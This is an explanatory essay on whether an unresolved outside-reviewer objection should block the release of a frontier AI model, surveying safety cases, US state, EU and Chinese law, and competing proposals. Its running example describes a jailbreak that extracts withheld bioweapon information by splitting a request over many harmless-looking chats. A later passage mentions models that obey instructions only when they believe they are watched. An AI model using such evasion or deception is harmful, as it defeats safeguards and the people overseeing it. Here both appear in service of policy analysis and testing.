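# Whether an unresolved reviewer objection should block frontier AI deployment by default

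## What it means for an objection to block a release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Releasing or deploying such a model means letting people outside the company use it. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. A developer can later switch off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

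Before a release, outside experts may review the developer's claim that the model is safe enough. Sometimes they are unconvinced, the developer thinks they are wrong, and the disagreement is unresolved when the launch date arrives. Some rule then has to determine whether the release waits until somebody clears the objection or goes ahead unless somebody with authority stops it. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about which should be the default, and they often mean different things by "blocking".

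### The safety case and the people who check it

A developer can present its claim as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics complained that design rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their whole systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the practice might apply to AI. In the paper's account, a safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The developer has to explain why the tests its system passed are enough, so a list of passed tests does not qualify. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

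The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer is a person or body outside the development team. It may be a private evaluator such as METR, a government institute such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, or a regulator's own staff. The decision-maker may be the company's board or a regulator. Objections need a special rule only when the reviewer and the decision-maker are separate, since a regulator that does both jobs decides for itself whether its objection blocks the release.

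Suppose a developer has trained a model that, without its safeguards, could give a novice expert-level help towards a biological weapon. The developer concedes this in its safety case and relies on three safeguards. The model is trained to refuse, a second model screens conversations, and staff close suspicious accounts. The developer's evidence is that its own testers tried for several weeks and failed to get a usable answer. A private reviewer then tests the model for a month and finds that it can recover a good part of what the safeguards should withhold by spreading a request over many harmless-looking conversations. The developer patches the model against this method and adds that the recovered information is in textbooks anyway. The reviewer agrees that the patch stops this method but doubts that it would stop the next one. It disputes whether the developer's evidence shows that the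 safeguards are adequate, though it has not shown that anyone could build a weapon.

This is now an unresolved objection: a reviewer's stated reason for doubting a safety claim, which the developer has neither answered to the reviewer's satisfaction nor accepted. (Safety-case specialists call such a specific reason for doubt a defeater.)

More testing sometimes settles the disagreement, but the developer may be trying to show that a risk is below a very low threshold. In a sketch of a possible safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A month of testing cannot measure a probability that small, so the developer and the reviewer both have to extrapolate from failed attacks, and they can do so differently without either being careless.

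There is also no agreed method for resolving these disputes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and describes ways of anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper also separates problems where the science is unsettled from those where people agree on good practice but someone hasn't followed it. If the developer skipped a standard test, the reviewer can ask for it, and the result may settle the objection. But if nobody knows how many failed attacks are enough evidence, two competent teams can disagree indefinitely.

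The reviewer can also be wrong. Buhl and colleagues list the lack of capacity to review safety cases well among the main obstacles to using them. They also report an older criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review. An objection is evidence of a problem, but some objections are much stronger evidence than others.

### Four rules that people run together

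Under a blocking default, a reviewer's objection holds up the release until the reviewer withdraws it, the developer answers it, or someone with the power to overrule it does so. Under an advisory default, the release may proceed unless someone with authority acts on the objection.

A rule about objections does not cover a reviewer that runs out of time without objecting, so silence needs a separate rule. A legislature could let a stated objection block a release and still treat thirty days of silence as clearance. It could also require the developer to wait for the reviewer's report but allow the developer to ignore its findings. Suppose the evaluator in the example had finished only half its tests when the month ran out. If silence counts as clearance, the developer can release the model, and an evaluator that foresees this has a reason to file a weakly supported objection on the last day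 just to prevent the release.

A blocking default keeps a model unreleased until someone decides the dispute. That could be the reviewer, which would then hold a veto, but it could equally be the developer's board, a regulator, a court or a panel of experts. An argument against letting a private evaluator veto a product is therefore not yet an argument against a blocking default, though the two are often made together.

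The last stage is the appeal. If a regulator upholds the objection and rules that the release must stop or change, the developer may go to court. The model may stay off the market in the meantime, or the court may grant a stay, which suspends the regulator's decision until the appeal is over. Because litigation takes months and models become outdated quickly, whether the model is available during the appeal can matter more than the final judgment.

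Two legal ideas apply to all four rules. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of action is the duty to take the next formal step, and whoever bears it loses if that step isn't taken.

On the same facts, the side that bears the burden of proof is in the worse position. California's frontier AI law shifts this burden in its protections for employees who report dangers. An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then meet a higher standard, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

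The evidence in the biological-weapons example is inconclusive almost by design, so the outcome will probably depend on the burden of proof if someone rules on the objection, and it will depend on the burden of action if nobody does. The two burdens can lead to opposite outcomes. A statute might require developers to prove their models safe, but a model could still go on sale because no official had opened a proceeding before the release date.

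The advisory default has a weak form, in which nobody outside the company can act on the objection, and a stronger form, in which a regulator can. The example ends differently under the weak form, the stronger form, and a blocking default.

| Rule | Who must make the next move | How the objection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking default | The developer | The model stays unreleased until new evidence satisfies the reviewer, the reviewer relents, or a decision-maker overrules it. If everyone sits still, there is no release. |
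| Pure advice | Nobody | The developer patches what it thinks worth patching and releases on schedule. The objection survives in a report, if anyone publishes the report. |
| A regulator must uphold the objection | The regulator | The model goes out on schedule unless the regulator formally sides with the reviewer. If the regulator also bears the burden of proof, a draw goes to the developer. |

### What the law requires now

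California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, but none of these laws gives a reviewer's objection the power to block a release. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes duties to publish and to report. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

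The invented objection concerns catastrophic risk, which is the statute's subject. The statute's definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, which is close to the developer's remark about textbooks. Nobody outside the company has to assess that remark before launch, and the developer can publish its report and release the model the same day. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

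An objection could gain some legal weight indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it had promised in that framework to wait for a reviewer's clearance, it would break the law by releasing without that clearance. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for a breach is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this class. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

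New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model until they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not whether a reviewer is satisfied. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

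Illinois went furthest towards outside review. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and describes any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the law requires an annual compliance audit rather than a review of each model before launch, the model in the example could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor looked at how the company had handled it.

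According to Latham & Watkins, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Congress is also considering bills, including the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), which would have licensed outside bodies assess developers' frameworks.

The European Union has stronger powers, but they mostly apply once a model is on the market. Enforcement of its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, according to the timetable in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Developers that have signed the accompanying Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must normally engage independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. But under the Code, the developer judges whether the remaining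 risk is acceptable.

In the EU, the formal channel for warnings belongs to a scientific panel, not to the reviewer in the example. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, when it suspects a concrete risk at Union level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and an alert needs a simple majority of them. Under Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy, the AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, and it closes the alert if it decides not to. Neither article requires a release to wait during those two weeks.

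If the Office takes the matter up, *Article 92* of the European Commission's edition lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission may then ask for mitigations if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. *Article 93* of the same edition also lets the Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where it finds this necessary and appropriate. It can fine a developer that ignores the request. The objection could therefore lead to the model's removal from the European market, but only if the panel, the Office and the Commission each chose to act, and the burden of action lies on the public side throughout.

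China is the exception. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China expects registration before the service opens. The regulator both reviews the service and decides whether it can launch, so its doubts hold up a launch without a separate ruling, as does its failure to respond. A private evaluator's objection does not block a launch unless the regulator adopts it. The assessments have focused on prohibited content, especially political speech, so it is unclear how much attention a dispute over biological safeguards would get.

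## The case for holding a release until the objection is cleared

Supporters of a blocking default can concede that reviewers are often wrong. They argue that somebody has to bear the burden while a dispute is open, and that for the worst risks it should be the developer, who mostly loses time. They reason that some harms are permanent, and that officials who must step in to stop a launch often won't. They add that the developer holds most of the evidence and has a reason to share it when its product is stalled.

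### Why the developer should be the one to wait

The argument for holding a release starts from an asymmetry in how easily mistakes can be reversed. A developer that waited needlessly can release its model a month later, but nobody can recall a spreading pathogen or model weights that others have copied. Delay also does harm, so the asymmetry is a matter of degree. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper by 25 researchers, warns of large-scale loss of life and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It concludes that society cannot treat powerful frontier models as "safe unless proven unsafe".

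According to Bengio and colleagues, evaluations can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a model that failed in the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. In the biological-weapons example, the developer's testers found no way past the safeguards, but the reviewer found one within a month, which the developer then patched. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on a similar pattern before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Feynman treated the unexpected erosion of parts as a warning, because the survival of earlier flights did not guarantee the safety of the next one unless engineers completely understood the cause. By this reasoning, the developer's patch is weak evidence that the safeguards now work, because it stops one attack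 without explaining why the company's own testers missed it.

The developer is also better placed to find the explanation. It knows how it trained the model and can examine it for as long as it likes, while the reviewer had a month and whatever access the company allowed. Requiring the reviewer to prove an objection before it counts therefore puts the burden of proof on the side with less information. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate these systems reliably, which is one reason they would make developers prove that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year.

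Under an advisory default, the developer in the example has little incentive to test further, because it can already release its model. A new test might find nothing and change little, or it might confirm the reviewer's doubt and create an awkward record. If the release is on hold, the company loses revenue every week, so it has a reason to pay for whatever experiment would settle the question. It could try hundreds of variations on the reviewer's attack, or give the reviewer deeper access and another month.

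Competition makes voluntary restraint harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues expect that, without enforceable rules, companies may cut corners on safety to gain an edge. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says this has already happened. It says all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside rule prevented it. If that is right, companies can't be relied on to keep safety promises that nobody enforces. This is weaker support for the other half of the argument, that a compulsory hold would produce better evidence, because a company with a stalled launch wants to satisfy the reviewer and may not care as much about finding out the truth.

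The incentive also depends on whether any evidence would satisfy the reviewer. Wasil and colleagues suggest several kinds, including tests of what a model does and studies of its internal workings. In one proposed test, a developer would receive perhaps 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone, on inputs where all the models behave identically. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

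If no available evidence can clear the objection, the hold is in effect a ban until the science improves. Bengio and colleagues accept this for exceptionally capable systems, and want governments to be ready to halt their deployment until adequate protections exist. They also point out that it is easier to show a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. The company in the example could therefore release a version trained without the relevant biology while it continues to argue for releasing the full one.

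The claim that officials won't act has the least support. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. In the claim's favor, Sexton observes that two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would create private auditors with broad duties but never require anyone, public or private, to decide before launch whether to block a model. An official might easily leave that decision alone when the launch date is close and the danger is only a possibility.

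So officials do sometimes act quickly, but Sexton complains that nobody can predict when. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe, and it responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, also describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. This unpredictability changes the argument for holds more than it defeats it, because a hold that follows automatically from a qualified reviewer's objection depends less on which company the White House currently likes.

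### What the proposals would do with an open dispute

ARI's blueprint has the clearest rule. It would apply to developers that have started or finished a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum safety standards, and each developer would publish a framework that meets them and states the conditions for stopping. If the two sides disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have "to halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved". In the biological-weapons example, the developer would therefore have to hold the model if the government's examiners shared the reviewer's doubt. ARI counts use inside the company as deployment, so the developer's own staff couldn't use the model either.

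ARI has also published a fictional account of how this might work at a company called Unicorn AI. Unicorn tells the government 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. Federal evaluators then have 30 days to test a version without its safeguards, and they can get more time only by giving a reason in writing. If they find nothing, Unicorn may proceed. In the story, they get much further on cyberattack tasks than Unicorn's own testers and cross a danger threshold in the company's framework. Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are sufficient, but the evaluators disagree. The government's lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. It offers more thorough tests and extra safeguards, keeps the model out of internal use while it works on them, and settles the matter within a few weeks.

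The story treats silence as clearance, and any such rule has to specify whether silence counts. But Unicorn gives way, so the story never reaches a deadlock. If Unicorn had repeated its tests and replied that the evaluators were still wrong, someone would have had to settle the dispute. ARI's blueprint gives the government the final decision on whether a developer has met the standards but sets no deadline, so an ordinary hold continues if officials do nothing. The blueprint does set time limits on emergency orders, which are meant for severe dangers that the standards did not foresee. Such an order lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it, and even then it lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period.

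The other proposals are vaguer. Wasil and colleagues would require a developer to show a regulator that each major risk is below a set threshold, such as 1 in 100,000 in their illustrative example for AI-enabled biological weapons. They also endorse a principle from the US standards agency NIST, that development and deployment should stop where the risk is unacceptable until people can manage it. Ideally, they write, a regulator would review the evidence and decide whether that point has come. They don't say what happens when an outside reviewer and the developer disagree. Presumably the model in the example would wait, since the developer hasn't shown that its risk is below the threshold, but a regulator that found the company more convincing could clear it over the reviewer's objection.

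Bengio and colleagues leave the same gap. They want governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt their deployment. A developer that needs a licence can't proceed until someone approves, whereas under a power to halt, the model is released unless someone intervenes. They place the burden of proof on developers but don't settle who has to act, which could decide the outcome in the example.

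Sexton is firm that a model that fails a mandatory review should not be released to the public. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the review. But he doesn't say whether an unanswered objection counts as a failure, and the reviewer in the example found reasons for doubt but didn't show that anyone could build a weapon.

The U.S. Senate bill that sounds toughest, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would not hold the model once the developer had cooperated. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer could not deploy an advanced model unless it took part and handed over what the department asked for, which might include the model's weights and training data. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the testing ends in a report on the risks, with no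 pass mark, and the bill doesn't require the tests to finish before launch. The developer in the example could take part, disagree with the report and release its model.

The bill uses the threat of a hold to obtain evidence. This addresses the developer's information advantage but gives the reviewer's objection no force. A stronger rule could follow, because the bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

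Legislatures have mostly preferred weaker rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering the period to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Congress may go further. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that Senate negotiators were drafting a power for the government to block certain models it judged unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. As Stan describes the power, the government would have to act to block a model, so an unresolved objection alone would not hold a release.

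At the other extreme, a summary from the Office of Senator Sanders describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development, whether or not anyone objects, until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

### Who can impose a hold, and for how long

In the strong version of a blocking default, an objection from any accredited reviewer is enough to hold the release. This is attractive because the developer can't get the model out by persuading a busy official to ignore the reviewer. But it also gives a private reviewing firm, or one team within it, considerable power over another company's product.

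None of the proposals above goes that far. ARI comes closest, because its halt follows from the dispute itself, but only the government could impose a binding consequence. Private auditors would enter in stages, once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. Even then, they would only check whether developers followed their frameworks, and the government would still judge whether those frameworks were adequate. In the biological-weapons example, the government would probably have to share the private reviewer's doubt before the release could be held.

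Under the moderate version, a hold is temporary, reversible and open to override. Sexton, for example, wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible to whatever extent possible". He says he isn't trying to give the government a standing veto, which he thinks it already has. He would also stagger releases so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first, which would reduce the harm from some holds. If the dispute is about hacking, defenders could use the model to find and repair weaknesses while everyone else waits. It is less clear who would get early access if the dispute is about biology.

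Sexton doesn't say what happens when the 60 days run out. If the developer can then release the model regardless of what anyone has found, it can wait out the objection, and the rule only delays the release. If the model is instead held until a named official rules on the objection, with day 60 as the deadline, the developer gets an answer and the official can't ignore the dispute. Only the second design still blocks release by default, and it works only if the official meets the deadline.

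A company can't recall published weights, so a rule that relies on reversing mistakes has to be stricter about open releases.

### The mistaken or captured reviewer

Suppose the reviewer in the example is wrong. The patch works, later attacks fail too, and the recovered information was in textbooks. The strong version would then have delayed a useful product because of one team's hunch. That team may also be slow to change its mind, since people will blame it for a disaster it let through but are unlikely to notice the benefits it delayed. Sexton raises a related worry about government review, since frontier models appear within months and the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

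In the later stages of ARI's plan, two examiners would assess each area of risk at each developer, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. An auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and examiners would rotate. The plan would also limit moves between jobs at auditors, regulators and developers.

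Most of these measures guard against a reviewer that is too friendly to the developer and so raises too few objections. They do less about a reviewer that is honest but overcautious. In that case, the developer needs someone who can promptly overrule the reviewer, which is a strong reason to prefer the moderate version. Unicorn's story is not a test of this point, because the evaluators in it have better tools than the company and turn out to be right.

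Whoever can overrule a reviewer can also be pressured. Sexton warns that if the executive branch controls releases, this or a future administration could use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit would pay them, and he thinks a badly designed system could turn them into rubber stamps. A court could check either abuse, though a slow ruling would lengthen the hold.

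### Rivals that nobody reviews

A hold also helps competitors that escape review. They can take the delayed company's customers while it answers questions, and if they are less careful, the public may end up using a more dangerous model.

The obvious reply to concerns about losing ground to competitors in the same market is to review them all. Sexton would cover any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, including foreign companies. Supporters can also cite competition as a reason for a shared rule. Bengio and colleagues argue that, without breakthroughs in safety research, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take more risks. A careful company loses less by waiting if its competitors would have to wait in the same situation.

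That reply works only if the rule is applied evenly and covers the right companies. If a reviewer had held Fable 5 while a similar model with a similar flaw stayed on sale, customers would have switched to that model and the hold would have removed little risk. In ARI's scenario, the same federal specialists test for a given danger at every covered developer, so they may spot a weakness that two companies share. Covering the right companies is harder. ARI acknowledges that better algorithms may let models trained with less computing power match today's frontier. It wants the regulator to revise the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities, but until then a capable model trained with less computing power could escape review.

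Foreign developers that publish their weights are the hardest case, because a US regulator can't prevent people elsewhere from downloading them. Bengio and colleagues want national institutions that can help bring about international agreements, but that does little for a company whose launch is on hold this month. A better reply is that the harm depends on how long the hold lasts. In a few weeks, as in Unicorn's case, a developer would lose part of its lead in a market where new models appear every few months. In a year it could miss a whole generation of models, and a foreign rival might have released something just as dangerous by then. Foreign competition is therefore a much stronger objection to an open-ended hold than to one with a firm date for a decision.

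## The case for reviewers who advise but cannot stop a release

Outside review can be compulsory without giving the reviewer power over the launch. The reviewer tests the model and recommends changes, the public reads the findings, and the developer decides what to do. The fullest version of this view comes from OpenAI, which would itself be under review. Its blueprint for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), would have CAISI evaluate the most capable new models but give it no veto.

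### What OpenAI proposes

Congress would require these models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the system as people will use it. It could recommend mitigations, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

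Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it, perhaps for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". A stated objection would not delay a launch either.

Suppose CAISI is the reviewer in the biological-weapons example. It would report its doubts about the patch and might recommend another month of testing. The developer could publish these comments alongside its response and release the model the same afternoon. If CAISI had finished only half its tests by the deadline, it might have very few findings for the developer to answer.

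This is still more than US law now requires. A developer can apparently meet California's disclosure duty by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. CAISI tests some models before release, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under OpenAI's rule, the public would learn that government testers had examined a model and disagreed with the company about it.

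The duty would begin only once CAISI had the expertise and capacity to carry it out. OpenAI wants Congress to first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computing. Federal agencies would also have to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers might therefore wait for a late CAISI report, but it could sell to everyone else in the meantime.

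### Why the reviewer should not decide

OpenAI argues only briefly against giving CAISI a veto. It warns that a new institution takes time to become competent, calls gradual deployment beneficial, and prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

Evaluators may not yet know enough to give reliable verdicts. If so, an official who blocks a release does it partly on a guess. A mistaken recommendation does the developer less harm, because it can still launch after writing an awkward explanation, and other experts can read the same findings and explain why CAISI was wrong. But the developer is guessing too, and it has a financial stake in the answer. Immature science is a good reason to distrust anyone's verdict, but it doesn't settle whose verdict should prevail.

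A single gatekeeper can miss things or come under pressure. OpenAI would leave developers free to share a model with independent researchers and private testers before or alongside CAISI's review, so outsiders might find an attack that CAISI missed. A regulator with a veto could also allow this. Companies and politicians also have less reason to capture a body that can't block a product.

Developers could still influence CAISI's advice. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, notes that CAISI would work with developers on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development, and would rely on figures they supply. Khan considers this the most durable point of leverage in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts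 as dangerous. A developer with that much influence over the test has less reason to worry about who rules on the result.

The argument from gradual release is that real use can reveal dangers that testers did not think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare such gaps in testing to those in the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that testing in real use can produce insights that are hard to get in controlled settings. A developer that releases a model in stages, watches how people use it and adjusts the safeguards may find weaknesses that no reviewer would have found in a month. To protect this practice, OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs a fresh evaluation.

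Learning from a release works best for harms that are small and easy to see. Somebody who extracts weapon instructions won't report the flaw, and if the developer's monitoring also misses the attack, the developer learns nothing until the harm is done. Companies also have to do the follow-up work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

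OpenAI's remaining safeguard is liability. It opposes "blanket safe harbors", so a developer could still be liable for severe harm. If the reviewer's doubt about the next attack proved right, the people harmed could cite the published objection in court as evidence that the company had read the warning and released the model anyway. That prospect should make a company hesitate, at least over harms that a court could trace to its model and that the company could afford to pay for.

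### What a veto needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell explain why a veto might be premature. They study approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. They set out the conditions that make a veto workable in drug regulation, which is their model, and find that frontier AI met several of them poorly in 2024.

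| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product that the regulator can define | A particular molecule | Further training or new tools can change a model's risks, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new one |
| Firms that the regulator can identify | A known sponsor prepares the application | The original developers are mostly known, but other companies may deploy the model and know less about it |
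| Risks that tests can measure | Known side effects, with enough patients for statistics | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, and some harms that nobody has imagined |
| Tests that outsiders can observe | Firms register drugs under study, and outside scientists help design the trials | Developers share little and document their tests inconsistently |
| Control over unapproved products | Insurers and licensed professionals make secret sales difficult | Large training runs are detectable through data centers, but developers abroad may escape the rules |

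Carpenter and Ezell name two of these as the greatest obstacles: enforcing the tests and restrictions, and measurement, which is perhaps the most important. A drug regulator can estimate from thousands of patients how often a medicine damages the liver. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI-assisted biological attacks, and the reviewer in the example has only its own month of attempts.

Not all of this favors advice over a veto. If CAISI can't tell when a modified model needs a new evaluation, or can't see the developer's own tests, its recommendations will suffer as much as its decisions would. The paper's evidence supports OpenAI's position more on measurement than on the other conditions, because an evaluator can express partial doubt in a report, but a decision must either block or clear the model.

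Some conditions may also be easier to meet than they looked. Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval regulation depends partly on an industry having few large firms. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks that is few enough for the government to consider assessing them all itself. Progress on measurement is less apparent, and in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on it.

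The drug comparison also gives supporters of a veto one of their better arguments. A regulator usually sets a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A firm with other products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators' ability to write rules for testing depends heavily on their control over who gets to market. CAISI would have to rely on a legal duty alone to get the same cooperation. Since OpenAI doesn't specify when the evaluation period starts, a developer could use up much of it by granting access slowly.

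Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of a veto for AI. The United States began regulating medicines in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove drugs already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics and a series of crises. CAISI could follow a similar path, starting as an adviser and gaining a veto as its tests improve. OpenAI leaves some room for this, since it wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities.

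Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, on that path, the worst risks may arrive before regulators have learned the lessons they need. Drug regulators learned partly from disasters that society could survive and study. Carpenter and Ezell write that if a first AI disaster might leave conditions that are hard to escape, the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

### What publication and liability cannot undo

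Khan thinks the requirement for CAISI's evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint looks mandatory but works more like advice. A developer that disagrees with a finding can still deploy, though it faces publicity before the harm and liability after it. She considers publicity and liability workable for most of the plan but weakest for catastrophes, because paying damages doesn't reverse a biological attack. That is a large exception, since the plan's main purpose is to reduce the most severe risks.

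The liability is also vague. OpenAI doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would count as a defense. In the biological-weapons example, the developer might argue that it had cooperated with CAISI, published the objection and answered it, which is everything the blueprint calls for. A court might accept this as evidence of reasonable care, in which case the published objection would help the company as well as the people suing it.

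Published reports can also omit important details. Khan observes that developers would write their own transparency reports and choose what to redact, on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggests that they file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions. The problem would be worse for CAISI's findings on biology, because a description of how the reviewer got past the safeguards could help an attacker. The developer would therefore have a good reason to withhold the details that outsiders need to judge the objection.

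Khan's sharpest criticism concerns the deadline. If several developers submitted models in the same month, CAISI might have too few experts to test them all, and OpenAI's rule would then let developers release the models CAISI hadn't finished testing. The rule is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded, which Khan calls an inversion of the usual precautionary logic. More money may not solve this quickly. She reads a House draft as implying roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main constraints at that level to be classified computing and the cost of experts whom the companies also want to hire.

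Khan proposes that Congress either give CAISI enough funding for its workload or change what happens when it is late. A missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, a few more weeks might let the evaluator finish the second half of its tests. Khan doesn't specify how long the extension should last or what would happen if CAISI missed the new deadline too.

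An extension would help a reviewer that has run out of time, but the original dispute was with a reviewer that had finished and was still unconvinced. After the extra weeks, CAISI could report the same doubt, and the developer could still release the model. Khan notes that the design removes the system's only hard stop, but she also calls it a legitimate liberal value to avoid putting "a single government censor" between a company and a release.

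OpenAI does not appear to have answered her directly. In July its chief global affairs officer again presented state laws as the groundwork for a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The best answer in the blueprint is its phasing. If evaluations become mandatory only when CAISI is ready for them, overload should be uncommon. But an agency that is ready in its first year may fall behind by its third, when developers release more models and the tests take longer. A defender of the deadline could reply that extensions also invite abuse, since an agency that can keep renewing them can block a release indefinitely. A single extension with a fixed end would meet that objection with little burden on the developer.

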